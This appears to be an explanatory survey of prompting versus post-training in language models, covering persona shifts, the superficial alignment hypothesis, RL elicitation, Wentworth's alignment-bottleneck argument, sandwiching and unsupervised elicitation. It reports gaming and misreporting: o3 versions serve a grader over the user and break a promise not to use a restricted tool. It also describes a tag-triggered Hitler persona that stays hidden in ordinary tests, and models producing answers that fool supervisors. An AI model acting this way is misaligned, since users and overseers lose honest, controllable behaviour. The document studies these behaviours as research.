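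In 2026 Berczi, Kim and colleagues showed that a few harmless facts in the prompt can change the character. They used biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, written as questions and answers, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border." None of the facts named him or expressed a political view. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct identified itself as Hitler about half the time after six facts, and nearly always after 15. Its answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, also became less aligned. Their average score from an AI judge fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74.

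The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and GPT-4.1, both post-trained models. A base model has had no training that favours the assistant, so fewer facts would presumably shift it, but these experiments don't test that. The shift followed the S-shaped curve that the Bayesian account predicts if each fact multiplies the odds of a character. It also depended on the facts pointing to a character that the model had learned well. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names had essentially no effect.

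An unintended character can also be hard to notice. Berczi and colleagues used a prompt that mixed facts about Hitler, inside special tags, with ordinary AI answers outside them. The model identified as Hitler when a question had the tags, and mostly behaved as a normal assistant when it didn't. Someone who tested this prompt only with untagged questions could easily conclude that it was safe. It is therefore worth testing an assistant prompt with questions in every format that appears in it, and asking the model who it is as well as giving it tasks.

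A model playing a character that says false things may still know the truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had post-trained models play 15 historical characters and used probes to see which statements the models represented internally as true. As Darwin, for example, a model might say that light travels through an invisible "aether". Prompts and biographical facts reliably changed what the models said but had little effect on the internal representation of truth. The probes may have measured how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. If they did measure truth, the model still had the correct answer, and a prompt that established a different character could bring it out.

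## Choosing between prompting and training

An assistant prompt has to accompany every request. Training takes data and computing power at the start, but afterwards the user needs to supply much less with each request. Training can also make a model succeed at tasks it used to fail, though researchers disagree about how much of that improvement is new ability.

### What training added to GPT-3

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps:

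1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests, with good responses that hired contractors had written.
2. For 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses. A second model, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred.
3. Using 31,000 requests without human labels, reinforcement learning raised the probability of responses that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the model close to the one from step 1.

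For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same request x, the reward model's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where r is the score and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of 2 means a predicted 88% chance that a contractor would prefer the first response.

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on requests from customers whose data was not used in training. In a separate comparison at equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt that set it up to follow instructions cut this to 71%. The prompt removed two-fifths of InstructGPT's lead above 50%, which is a lot for a change that needed no training, but most of the lead remained. A second group of raters, who had supplied none of the training data, had similar preferences.

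Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. It cut how often the model made things up from 41% to 21% on requests that called only for information in the supplied text. But it lowered scores on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third training step didn't fully restore them. The prompt still mattered after training. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but not when that request was left out.

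Whether training beat prompting depended on the training data. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic language tasks. Raters liked these models about as much as the original GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. The researchers thought this was partly because the academic tasks were mostly classification and question answering, while about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing.

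### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Since so little training can change a model's behavior so much, the training may teach the model little that is new. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches the model which formats to use with people. LIMA, the 2023 paper that proposed it, made a base model follow instructions well by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. URIAL got similar results with three examples in the prompt and no training, which also fits the hypothesis.

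*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes two lines of criticism of that hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) reasoned that if the model already had the ability, scores should level off after a few examples, but found that on many tasks they didn't. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) counted knowledge as superficial if retraining only the model's output layer could bring it out. By that standard, school maths problems needed more than superficial knowledge.

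Both criticisms depend on what "knowledge" and "capabilities" mean, and the hypothesis includes no definition of either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace these words with a quantity they call task complexity.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

A task T consists of possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of reaching an average score of at least δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that does it:

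$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

P_θ is a program P that can use the model's weights without counting them toward its length. Without the weights, a program that solves school maths problems would presumably have to be very long, because it would need to contain everything required to understand the questions. The hypothesis is that, for many such tasks, a short program is enough when the weights are available. There is no fixed threshold for "short" or for a good score, so the researchers plot score against program length.

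This puts three ways of adapting a model on the same scale:

- A prompt becomes a program that contains the compressed prompt and adds it to every input.
- A small dataset becomes a program that unpacks the data, fine-tunes the model on it, and then answers the questions.
- An adapter, a small set of extra weights, becomes a program that contains those weights and attaches them to the model.

The model itself compresses the text. A token to which it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the length. Standard software libraries don't count towards the length.

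These are some of the results for models that had finished pretraining but not post-training. GSM8K is the set of school maths problems from earlier sections, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | GSM8K | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo-3-32B | GSM8K | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | English to French | 3,992 | 34.4 BLEU |
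| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | about 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | IFEval | about 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | GSM8K | about 50 billion | 58.4% |

With no adaptation, none of the three models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K. The 4,358 bits in the first row are only 545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text. Gaining another six points on Olmo-3-32B took roughly 275 times as many bits. Prompts mostly did best at the shortest program lengths, fine-tuning on small datasets did best at intermediate lengths, and adapters did best at the longest.

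The last row is much less favourable to the hypothesis. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up 48 billion bits, so SmolLM3's best program was about as long as a complete new set of weights. An adaptation that large is not superficial. The hypothesis looks right for reaching a good score on these tasks but doubtful for reaching the best one, which is roughly what the first group of critics had said.

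After post-training, Olmo-3-7B and SmolLM3 gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes), so a short prompt was enough to get close to their best performance. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%. Both effects may be partly due to the post-training data, which for both models included the training sets for GSM8K and IFEval.

These lengths are all upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist and no algorithm can find the shortest one in general. They also leave out the work of finding the program. A 545-byte prompt could take thousands of trials to discover, so a task with low task complexity may still be hard for a user to elicit.

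### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The same argument is more actively debated for RL with answers that a program can check. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with their RL-trained versions on maths problems. The RL versions had a higher pass@1, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a longer run, RL raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

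An extreme example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each problem on 5% of attempts, and RL makes it solve 60% of the problems on every attempt and the rest on none. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 60%, but pass@64 falls from 96% to 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, even though it can solve fewer problems.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. Among AIME problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. They also gave the base models no worked examples, which if anything understated what those models could do. (A two-token cue was later enough to match RL on one maths test.)

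There is a simple reason why RL might stay within the base model's range. GRPO, the method behind many of these models, samples a group of responses to each problem and gives response i the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ_r are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every response fails, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the weights, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out. A problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts produces a success in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

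The main reply to the claim that RL only sharpens existing abilities is that longer training can add new ones. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, accepts that RL mostly sharpens reasoning the base model already has, but cites work in which prolonged RL expanded it. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found something similar on a small scale. At first, RL mostly taught a 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model to put its answers in the format the grader required. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers were graded regardless of format.

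That is a real gain in performance, but it doesn't show whether the ability was new. In a separate test, Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a maths model got wrong under greedy decoding before RL but solved after it. The original model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. They didn't run this check on the model with the extra 2,000 steps, where it would have been most informative.

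Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, had more control over what the models knew beforehand. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another added three to the first digit. Qu taught small models both operations separately and then used RL to train them on sequences that mixed the two. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, in per cent:

| Mixed examples before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after |
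|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100 |

Performing both operations perfectly wasn't enough for RL to work, because RL had nothing to reward until the model sometimes produced a complete solution. A hundred mixed examples were enough to get it started. Gemma-3-1B went from 0% to 47.6% without any mixed examples, apparently because it could already solve a few problems. These successes didn't show up on the test set, but Qu found that Gemma could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

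Cai and colleagues applied a similar remedy to real maths problems. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions, and then ran RL. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. At least three of the five starting models were already post-trained, and the solutions came from a stronger model, so this isn't evidence that RL creates ability by itself. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's reasoning expanded what a base model could solve.

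RL may also teach a model to combine skills in new ways. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models had to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value. After RL, they could handle more numbers than in training, and expressions with unfamiliar structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model reached 73.7% accuracy on chains of three linked problems after RL on linked pairs, compared with 46.4% after RL on single problems. But in *OMEGA* (2025), RL improved separate maths skills without reliably improving accuracy on problems that combined them, and accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

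### Elicitation and creation

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that post-training should be classified by its effect on what a model can do, rather than by whether it uses RL or supervised fine-tuning. Elicitation makes a model more likely to do what it could already do within a practical budget, while creation brings new behaviour within reach. Supervised fine-tuning can create capabilities if its examples come from a stronger model, and RL that stays close to the original model can only elicit them.

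Their analysis starts from RL that maximises reward R with a penalty β on moving away from the base model p₀. For two possible responses a and b, the best solution q satisfies

$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

Suppose a correct solution is 1,000 times less likely than the usual wrong one, and earns a reward of 1 while the wrong one earns 0. With β = 0.2, training raises the correct solution's share of their combined probability from 0.1% to about 13%. With β = 0.1, the share rises to about 96%. On a benchmark, this would look like a large gain in ability, although training had only reweighted two responses that the base model could already produce.

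The distinction between eliciting an ability and creating one is useful, but the boundary depends on the sampling budget. If a base model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher who samples 64 responses will probably conclude that training created the ability, while one who samples 100,000 will conclude that training elicited it. Even a rise in pass@64 is ambiguous, because it can come from making very rare successes more common. Li and Liu accept that what counts as reachable depends on the sampling method and budget, and they offer no single way to measure it. For someone deciding how to train a model, the practical question is whether the model ever succeeds within the number of attempts the training budget allows.

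Light training is a poor way to add a skill that a model lacks. Allen-Zhu describes earlier experiments in which a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions couldn't learn to correct errors unless the extra training lasted about as long as pretraining. Teaching a model new facts also takes a lot of data. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, calls learning new knowledge from small, specialised collections of text "highly data-inefficient", and expands such collections with synthetic text before training on them.

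### Counting the person's time

A benchmark score leaves out the person who writes the prompt and checks the answer. Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues, in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, included that work in a comparison they published in 2022. Averaged over cases, their cost of doing a task n times by hand is

$$C_H(n) = n\,(L_H + \beta G)$$

and the cost of doing it with a model is

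$$C_{H,M}(n) = \alpha D + n\,\big[L_M + \gamma(W + U) + \delta V\big]$$

L_H and L_M measure how far the answers fall short of being useful, from 0 to 1. G is the time it takes to do the task by hand. Using the model takes time to devise a prompt (D), fit it to each case (W), extract the answer (U), and check it (V). The Greek letters weight time against quality (β here is unrelated to the RL penalty). Only D is not repeated for each case. If the weighted total of time and quality loss per case is higher with the model than without it, no number of uses will make the model worthwhile.

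The researchers had 36 volunteers do four tasks with an early instruction-tuned GPT-3, and 34 others do them by hand. The volunteers themselves rated how useful the results were.

| Task | Time with GPT-3 | Shortfall with GPT-3 | Shortfall by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating discounts | Longer | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Emailing a customer about an investment | Longer | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Suggesting a recipe from given ingredients | Longer | 0.35 | 0.35 |
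| Writing a song for a small child | No clear difference | 0.47 | 0.47 |

GPT-3 did not clearly save time on any task, and it made two of them worse. Some of the failures were due to the prompts, since a third of those for the email left out information that the model needed. Each volunteer did only three cases per task, so the time spent devising a prompt was spread over few cases. The times are weak evidence about current models, but the formula still applies, and checking can easily still take the most time even after the answers have improved.

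Training takes more work up front than prompting but can reduce the work each answer requires. Suppose that devising a prompt takes 2 hours and leaves 60 seconds of work per answer, while preparing data and training takes 40 hours and leaves 20 seconds. Training saves time overall after 3,420 answers, not counting the cost of computing or any difference in the harm done by errors.

### A decision procedure

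1. **Check the access to weights.** Without the weights, or a fine-tuning service from the developer, prompting is the only choice. If a suitable post-trained model exists, try it with a short prompt before training a base model, because its developer has already paid for the general part of the training.
2. **Estimate the number of uses.** Work out the break-even point as above, with times from a small trial. For a task that will come up a few dozen times, a prompt is usually the better choice even if it needs some correction by hand.
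3. **Set the required reliability and test for it.** About 300 fresh cases without an error are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If the best prompt can't pass and a person can't check every answer, consider training, and give the trained model the same test.
4. **Count the available examples.** A handful belongs in the prompt. With around a thousand good ones, fine-tuning is worth trying, provided they resemble the real requests. A prompt that works but is too long can supply the training data itself, through context distillation.
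5. **See whether a program can check the answers.** If it can, sample the base model at least 64 times on each of a few hundred problems. Where it sometimes succeeds, RL can make success more frequent, and for a small number of uses it may be cheaper to keep sampling and checking. Where it can do the parts but never the whole, fine-tune it on complete solutions first. If it can't do the parts either, look for a better base model before paying for a long training run.

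## Whether alignment becomes the bottleneck as models scale

Looking for a better base model only helps if better ones keep coming. In July 2020 John Wentworth expected that they would, and asked what would then limit their usefulness. The argument has four steps:

1. Capability was the main limit at the time. GPT-3 had little "working memory" and a poor understanding of the world, though with a careful prompt it could perhaps already write advertising copy or edit text.
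2. Capability had a clear path upwards. Developers could keep making models larger and training them on more data, which would soon make them good enough for many valuable tasks.
3. Specification, or telling a model what you want in a form it will act on, had no such path. Hardly anyone was researching it. Some easy improvements probably remained, but nobody knew how hard the problem would be after those.
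4. Specification would therefore become the main limit once models were capable enough.

Wentworth called specification an alignment problem, and thought few-shot prompting a rather primitive way to solve it.

A simple formula makes "limit" more exact. Let c be the share of requests that a model could fulfil with the right prompt, and a the share of those that it fulfils with the prompt it actually gets. The share it fulfils is then

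$$u = c \times a$$

Perfect prompting would add c(1 − a) to this, and perfect capability would add a(1 − c) if a stayed the same. The first gain is larger when c is greater than a, so the smaller factor is the bottleneck.

GPT-3's arithmetic scores give rough values for c and a if we treat its score with fifty examples as c. On three-digit addition, c is 80% and a is 43% with a bare question, so a better prompt would have helped more than a better model. On two-digit multiplication, c is 29% and a is 68%, so capability was the limit. Wentworth's first step was probably right for people who knew how to write prompts, but the prompt could already be the bigger problem for someone who typed in bare questions.

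As c approaches 1, a becomes the bottleneck unless it rises too. Early evidence on whether a rises with scale was mixed. Askell and colleagues' assistant prompt helped large models more than small ones, but the harm from buggy examples also grew with the size of Codex.

### Maxwell's objections

John Maxwell, who argued with Wentworth in the comments, thought the problem was much more ordinary. He said that giving a pretrained model solved examples combines two standard methods, learning from unlabelled data and from labelled data, and that researchers had studied this combination for years. In his view, GPT-3 only completed text because OpenAI had built the interface that way. He thought the company could instead accept a list of inputs and outputs, collect corrections from users, and probably solve the problem with a few months of dedicated work.

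Wentworth replied that good tools already existed for tasks people can easily express as labelled examples, and that the other tasks were the difficult ones. Maxwell suggested that training a model on pairs of software descriptions and finished programs would come close to teaching it to do what people mean. Wentworth pointed out that giving a programmer a written description and accepting whatever comes back is known to work badly. Maxwell answered that if writing the program takes no effort, the user can change the description and try again. People now work with coding assistants in much the same way.

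Maxwell also worried that "alignment" would become a name for any difference between a current system and an ideal one. Wentworth's test was that a failure isn't an alignment failure if better general predictive power would fix it. By this test, GPT-3's trouble with carrying digits was a capability failure. Answering a question with another question was an alignment failure, because a perfect predictor might do the same.

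Wentworth and Maxwell disagreed most deeply about how hard it is to point at a concept inside a model. Wentworth accepted that a large model would contain a great deal of information about human values, just as a perfect physical simulation of some people would, but he thought it would be hard to pick out "human values" from the rest. Maxwell thought this was the same kind of problem as teaching a network to recognize koalas, which takes only a few labelled photos if the network has already learned to tell other animals apart.

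But the labels come from somebody looking at a photo and typing "koala". Wentworth argued that a powerful enough model would predict the labels best by modelling that process, mistakes included, instead of modelling koalas. The difference hardly matters for photos of animals. But if the label is "this is good for people", the model learns to predict what gets the label, and a system that pursues whatever gets the label may do things that only look good. Maxwell suggested keeping several different models that fit the data, asking for more labels where the models disagree, and acting only where they agree. Wentworth did not think anyone could know in advance when such a method would stop working.

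### The first prediction: a market for alignment tricks

The first of Wentworth's two predictions was that companies would start paying for better ways to get models to do what people want. Wentworth expected the early methods to be improvised and barely good enough. Attention would turn to more robust methods later, once the easy problems were solved and most of the remaining value lay in rare cases.

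The first half came true within two years. Raters preferred even a small InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, so training a model to follow instructions improved its responses to customers' requests more than making it a hundred times larger did. This is very direct evidence of an alignment bottleneck. Few people had expected instruction training to help so much compared with scale. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, still thought that companies would often find it cheaper to improve results by making the model bigger.

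The amount of human labour grew quickly from InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked requests. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preferences for the Llama 2 chat models of 2023. Companies now also advertise alignment. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model both the most intelligent and the best aligned in the world. This shows that OpenAI expects customers to care about alignment, though it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

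This success also counts against the third step of the argument, because developers could improve specification by collecting more feedback and training on it, much as they could improve capability by adding data and parameters. Maxwell was largely right that engineering would fix GPT-3's interface, although it took longer than a few months and relied on rankings of responses as well as examples. After such training, some models came close to their best scores with only a short prompt, so capability again became the limit on many everyday tasks.

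### The second prediction: text that no person has written

The second prediction was that alignment would become a much harder bottleneck once models passed human ability in some areas. A model trained to imitate human writing is hard to steer towards tasks that people can't do, even if it can do them.

Wentworth's example was a cheap fusion generator. Suppose a model had learned enough physics to design one. The user needs a prompt that, in human writing, would be followed by a working design, but most documents presented as containing such a design are by cranks. The user could instead write headings such as "electric motor", "radio antenna" and "water pump", each with an accurate description, and then the heading "fusion generator". The model might continue with a real design or with science-fiction jargon, depending on which it assigns a higher probability.

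A document containing a working design has a prior probability close to zero, so a clever heading can multiply its odds by 100 and still leave them tiny. Maxwell suggested opening with a university press release about an important discovery, or with an article from *Nature*. This makes careful writing more likely, but a press release about a discovery that nobody has made is most likely to be fiction or a hoax, so a working design remains unlikely.

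Maxwell also asked why anyone should expect a system that imitates people to exceed them. Wentworth answered that one model can exceed any single person in breadth by combining abilities spread across many people. For example, it might translate between more languages than any human translator. That kind of superhuman ability is easy to ask for because each part of it has human examples.

By 2026 models' abilities went beyond breadth of knowledge. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that November. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method using only polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. This problem in theoretical computer science had been open since the late 1970s, so the models had no human proof to imitate.

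The prediction was about models trained to imitate human writing, and developers got around it by adding other kinds of training. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says has also helped to solve long-open mathematical problems, was trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. When a program can check an answer, training can reward a correct solution even if it would be unlikely in human writing. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For a problem like this, the formal statement specifies the task, so the user doesn't have to write a prompt that makes the answer a likely continuation.

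Wentworth was right that a prompt alone would be a poor tool for this, but the problem didn't become the much harder bottleneck he expected, at least in mathematics. The fusion generator is different because testing one could mean building it, whereas a computer can check a formal proof quickly.

### Work that is hard to grade

If checking is what matters, models should do worse on ordinary work that can't be graded automatically, even where people do it well. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, graded by the standards it applies to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026).

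In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

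A better prompt might fix some of these faults. If a model stops at its first attempt, a user could ask for five attempts and have it choose the best. But the models also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they might well choose badly. This poor judgment of quality looks more like a limit on capability, though scores alone can't distinguish it from a habit that a different prompt or a little training would remove.

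Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks make models look better than they are at real jobs, including that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models towards them. Ease of grading matters in training too, since reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. In 2026, trouble seems to begin where easy and reliable grading ends, whereas Wentworth expected it to begin where human ability ends. Grading can become difficult well below the limit of human ability, as with planning a research project, or stay easy and reliable well above it, as with a formal proof.

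### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors

Cotra proposed in 2021 that researchers practise on this problem before it became urgent. She suspected that GPT-3 had been trained on enough medical text to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but its training led it to continue a prompt as a random internet user might. People who lacked the medical knowledge in that text would find it hard to get the model's best advice and to tell whether they had got it. She called such models "narrowly superhuman" and wanted researchers to align them without making them bigger.

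Her main suggestion, "sandwiching", puts a model between two groups of people, one better than the model at a task and one worse. The less skilled group has to train or question the model until its answers are as good as those it would give with the experts' help. For translation, people who speak only English might supervise a model that translates into French, perhaps with other models explaining the difficult phrases. Bilingual people would then check the result. The method is meant for tasks that have no experts, but testing it on tasks that do have them makes it possible to measure success.

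Cotra argued that companies would not do this work on their own, because they would choose easy tasks and hire the best available supervisors. Researchers using sandwiching deliberately exclude those supervisors to learn what works without them.

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, commented on a draft. Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 had medical knowledge that nobody could get it to use. But he wanted researchers to find that knowledge inside the network and make the model use it, and had less hope for methods that apply outside pressure to a system nobody understands. Evan Hubinger likewise thought that making language models' internal workings understandable was the most valuable research of this general type. Cotra was interested too, but doubted that tools borrowed from neuroscience would scale to models whose concepts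 people don't share.

Yudkowsky also considered sandwiching a separate and more ambitious project, because it tries to make a model do better than its training data. He thought it could be used to study accidental deception. A system that searches for answers people approve of will sometimes find answers that fool them, and a group that is harder to fool can reveal when this has happened. Another commenter was more pessimistic and expected any project that judged its success only by human feedback to fail, because it would produce things that look good to supervisors but aren't.

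### Eliciting an ability without human labels

If human labels are unreliable, one option is to do without them. Wen and colleagues tried this on base models with a method called internal coherence maximisation. It gives a model a set of unlabelled questions and searches for the labels that make most sense together, as judged by the model itself. The score for a labelled set D is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

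The first part measures how well the model predicts each label yᵢ for question xᵢ when the other labelled questions are in its prompt. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled correct. α sets the balance between the two parts. Without I(D), the search can score well by giving every question the same label, which is easy to predict.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks over time, so the search accepts fewer changes that lower the score as it goes on. It can also return to earlier questions, which lets it correct many of the random labels it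 started with.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on different sets of labels and measured accuracy on new questions, in per cent:

| Task | Labels from the dataset | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
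| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The dataset's labels are essentially correct for maths, truth and authorship. For Alpaca, each label is one person's opinion, and the model's own labels did better. On the first three tasks, the base models often did no better than chance with only Anthropic's assistant prompt, which establishes a helpful character. Labels that the models had produced themselves brought out the ability they already had.

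The blog posts come closest to Cotra's problem, because people are bad at guessing a blogger's gender. Five annotators averaged about 60%, and using their labels as examples failed to bring out the model's full ability. The researchers could confirm that the method worked because the bloggers had stated their gender, but they couldn't do this on a task with no known answers.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to build an assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

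*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It uses a pretrained model to measure simplicity, so that labels the model predicts well have short descriptions. Preferring short descriptions protects against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples exactly but does badly on new ones. The explanation also suggests that the method will fail when the simplest pattern by this measure is not the one the user has in mind.

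To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined a user who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. Accuracy was no better than chance, because nothing in the request or the poems revealed the preference. The method can find concepts that stand out to the model, but somebody still has to specify any others.

Real tasks may often be of the other kind. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on base versions of Llama 3.1. They included a cheaper relative of Wen and colleagues' search that produces labels of similar accuracy, and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of improving answers to hard ones. The tests removed three conveniences of the usual datasets:

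- Something other than truth stood out. In some maths problems, for example, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In a set of political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.
- Nearly all the training examples had the same correct label. In one test, 99% or 100% of the computer commands were harmless, and the method then had to recognise malicious ones.
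- Some questions had no right answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, where a good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the rest.

No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining several methods helped somewhat, but not enough. The political statements show the same problem in a new setting. The prompt specified the task and the model could probably do it, but the method elicited something else. A user sorting claims that nobody could verify would have no labels to check against, and so no easy way to notice this.

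### From missing the request to serving the grader

A trained model can fail by missing a request, as GPT-3 often did, or by working out what will earn a high score and doing that instead. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call the second failure reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from late in training reasons that it should please the grader and answers 4.

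Such examples don't show how common the behaviour is, and a model can try to satisfy the grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues therefore measured how far behaviour depends on what a model has learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents each, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one thing and a developer who wants the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then does what its grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader.

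In the most worrying test, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish its programming task without it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

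Compared with the documents about honesty, the documents about finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before this extra training. Its honesty after training on the honesty documents therefore seems to have depended on what it predicted the grader would reward.

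The same trend appeared, though more weakly, when the documents were about harmless matters of programming style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between users, developers and a fictional European law changed less. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a test of the method on versions of another model trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

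These results come from versions of o3 that had no safety training, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often a released model would behave like this, but they do show that reinforcement learning for capability can produce the tendency without anyone intending it.

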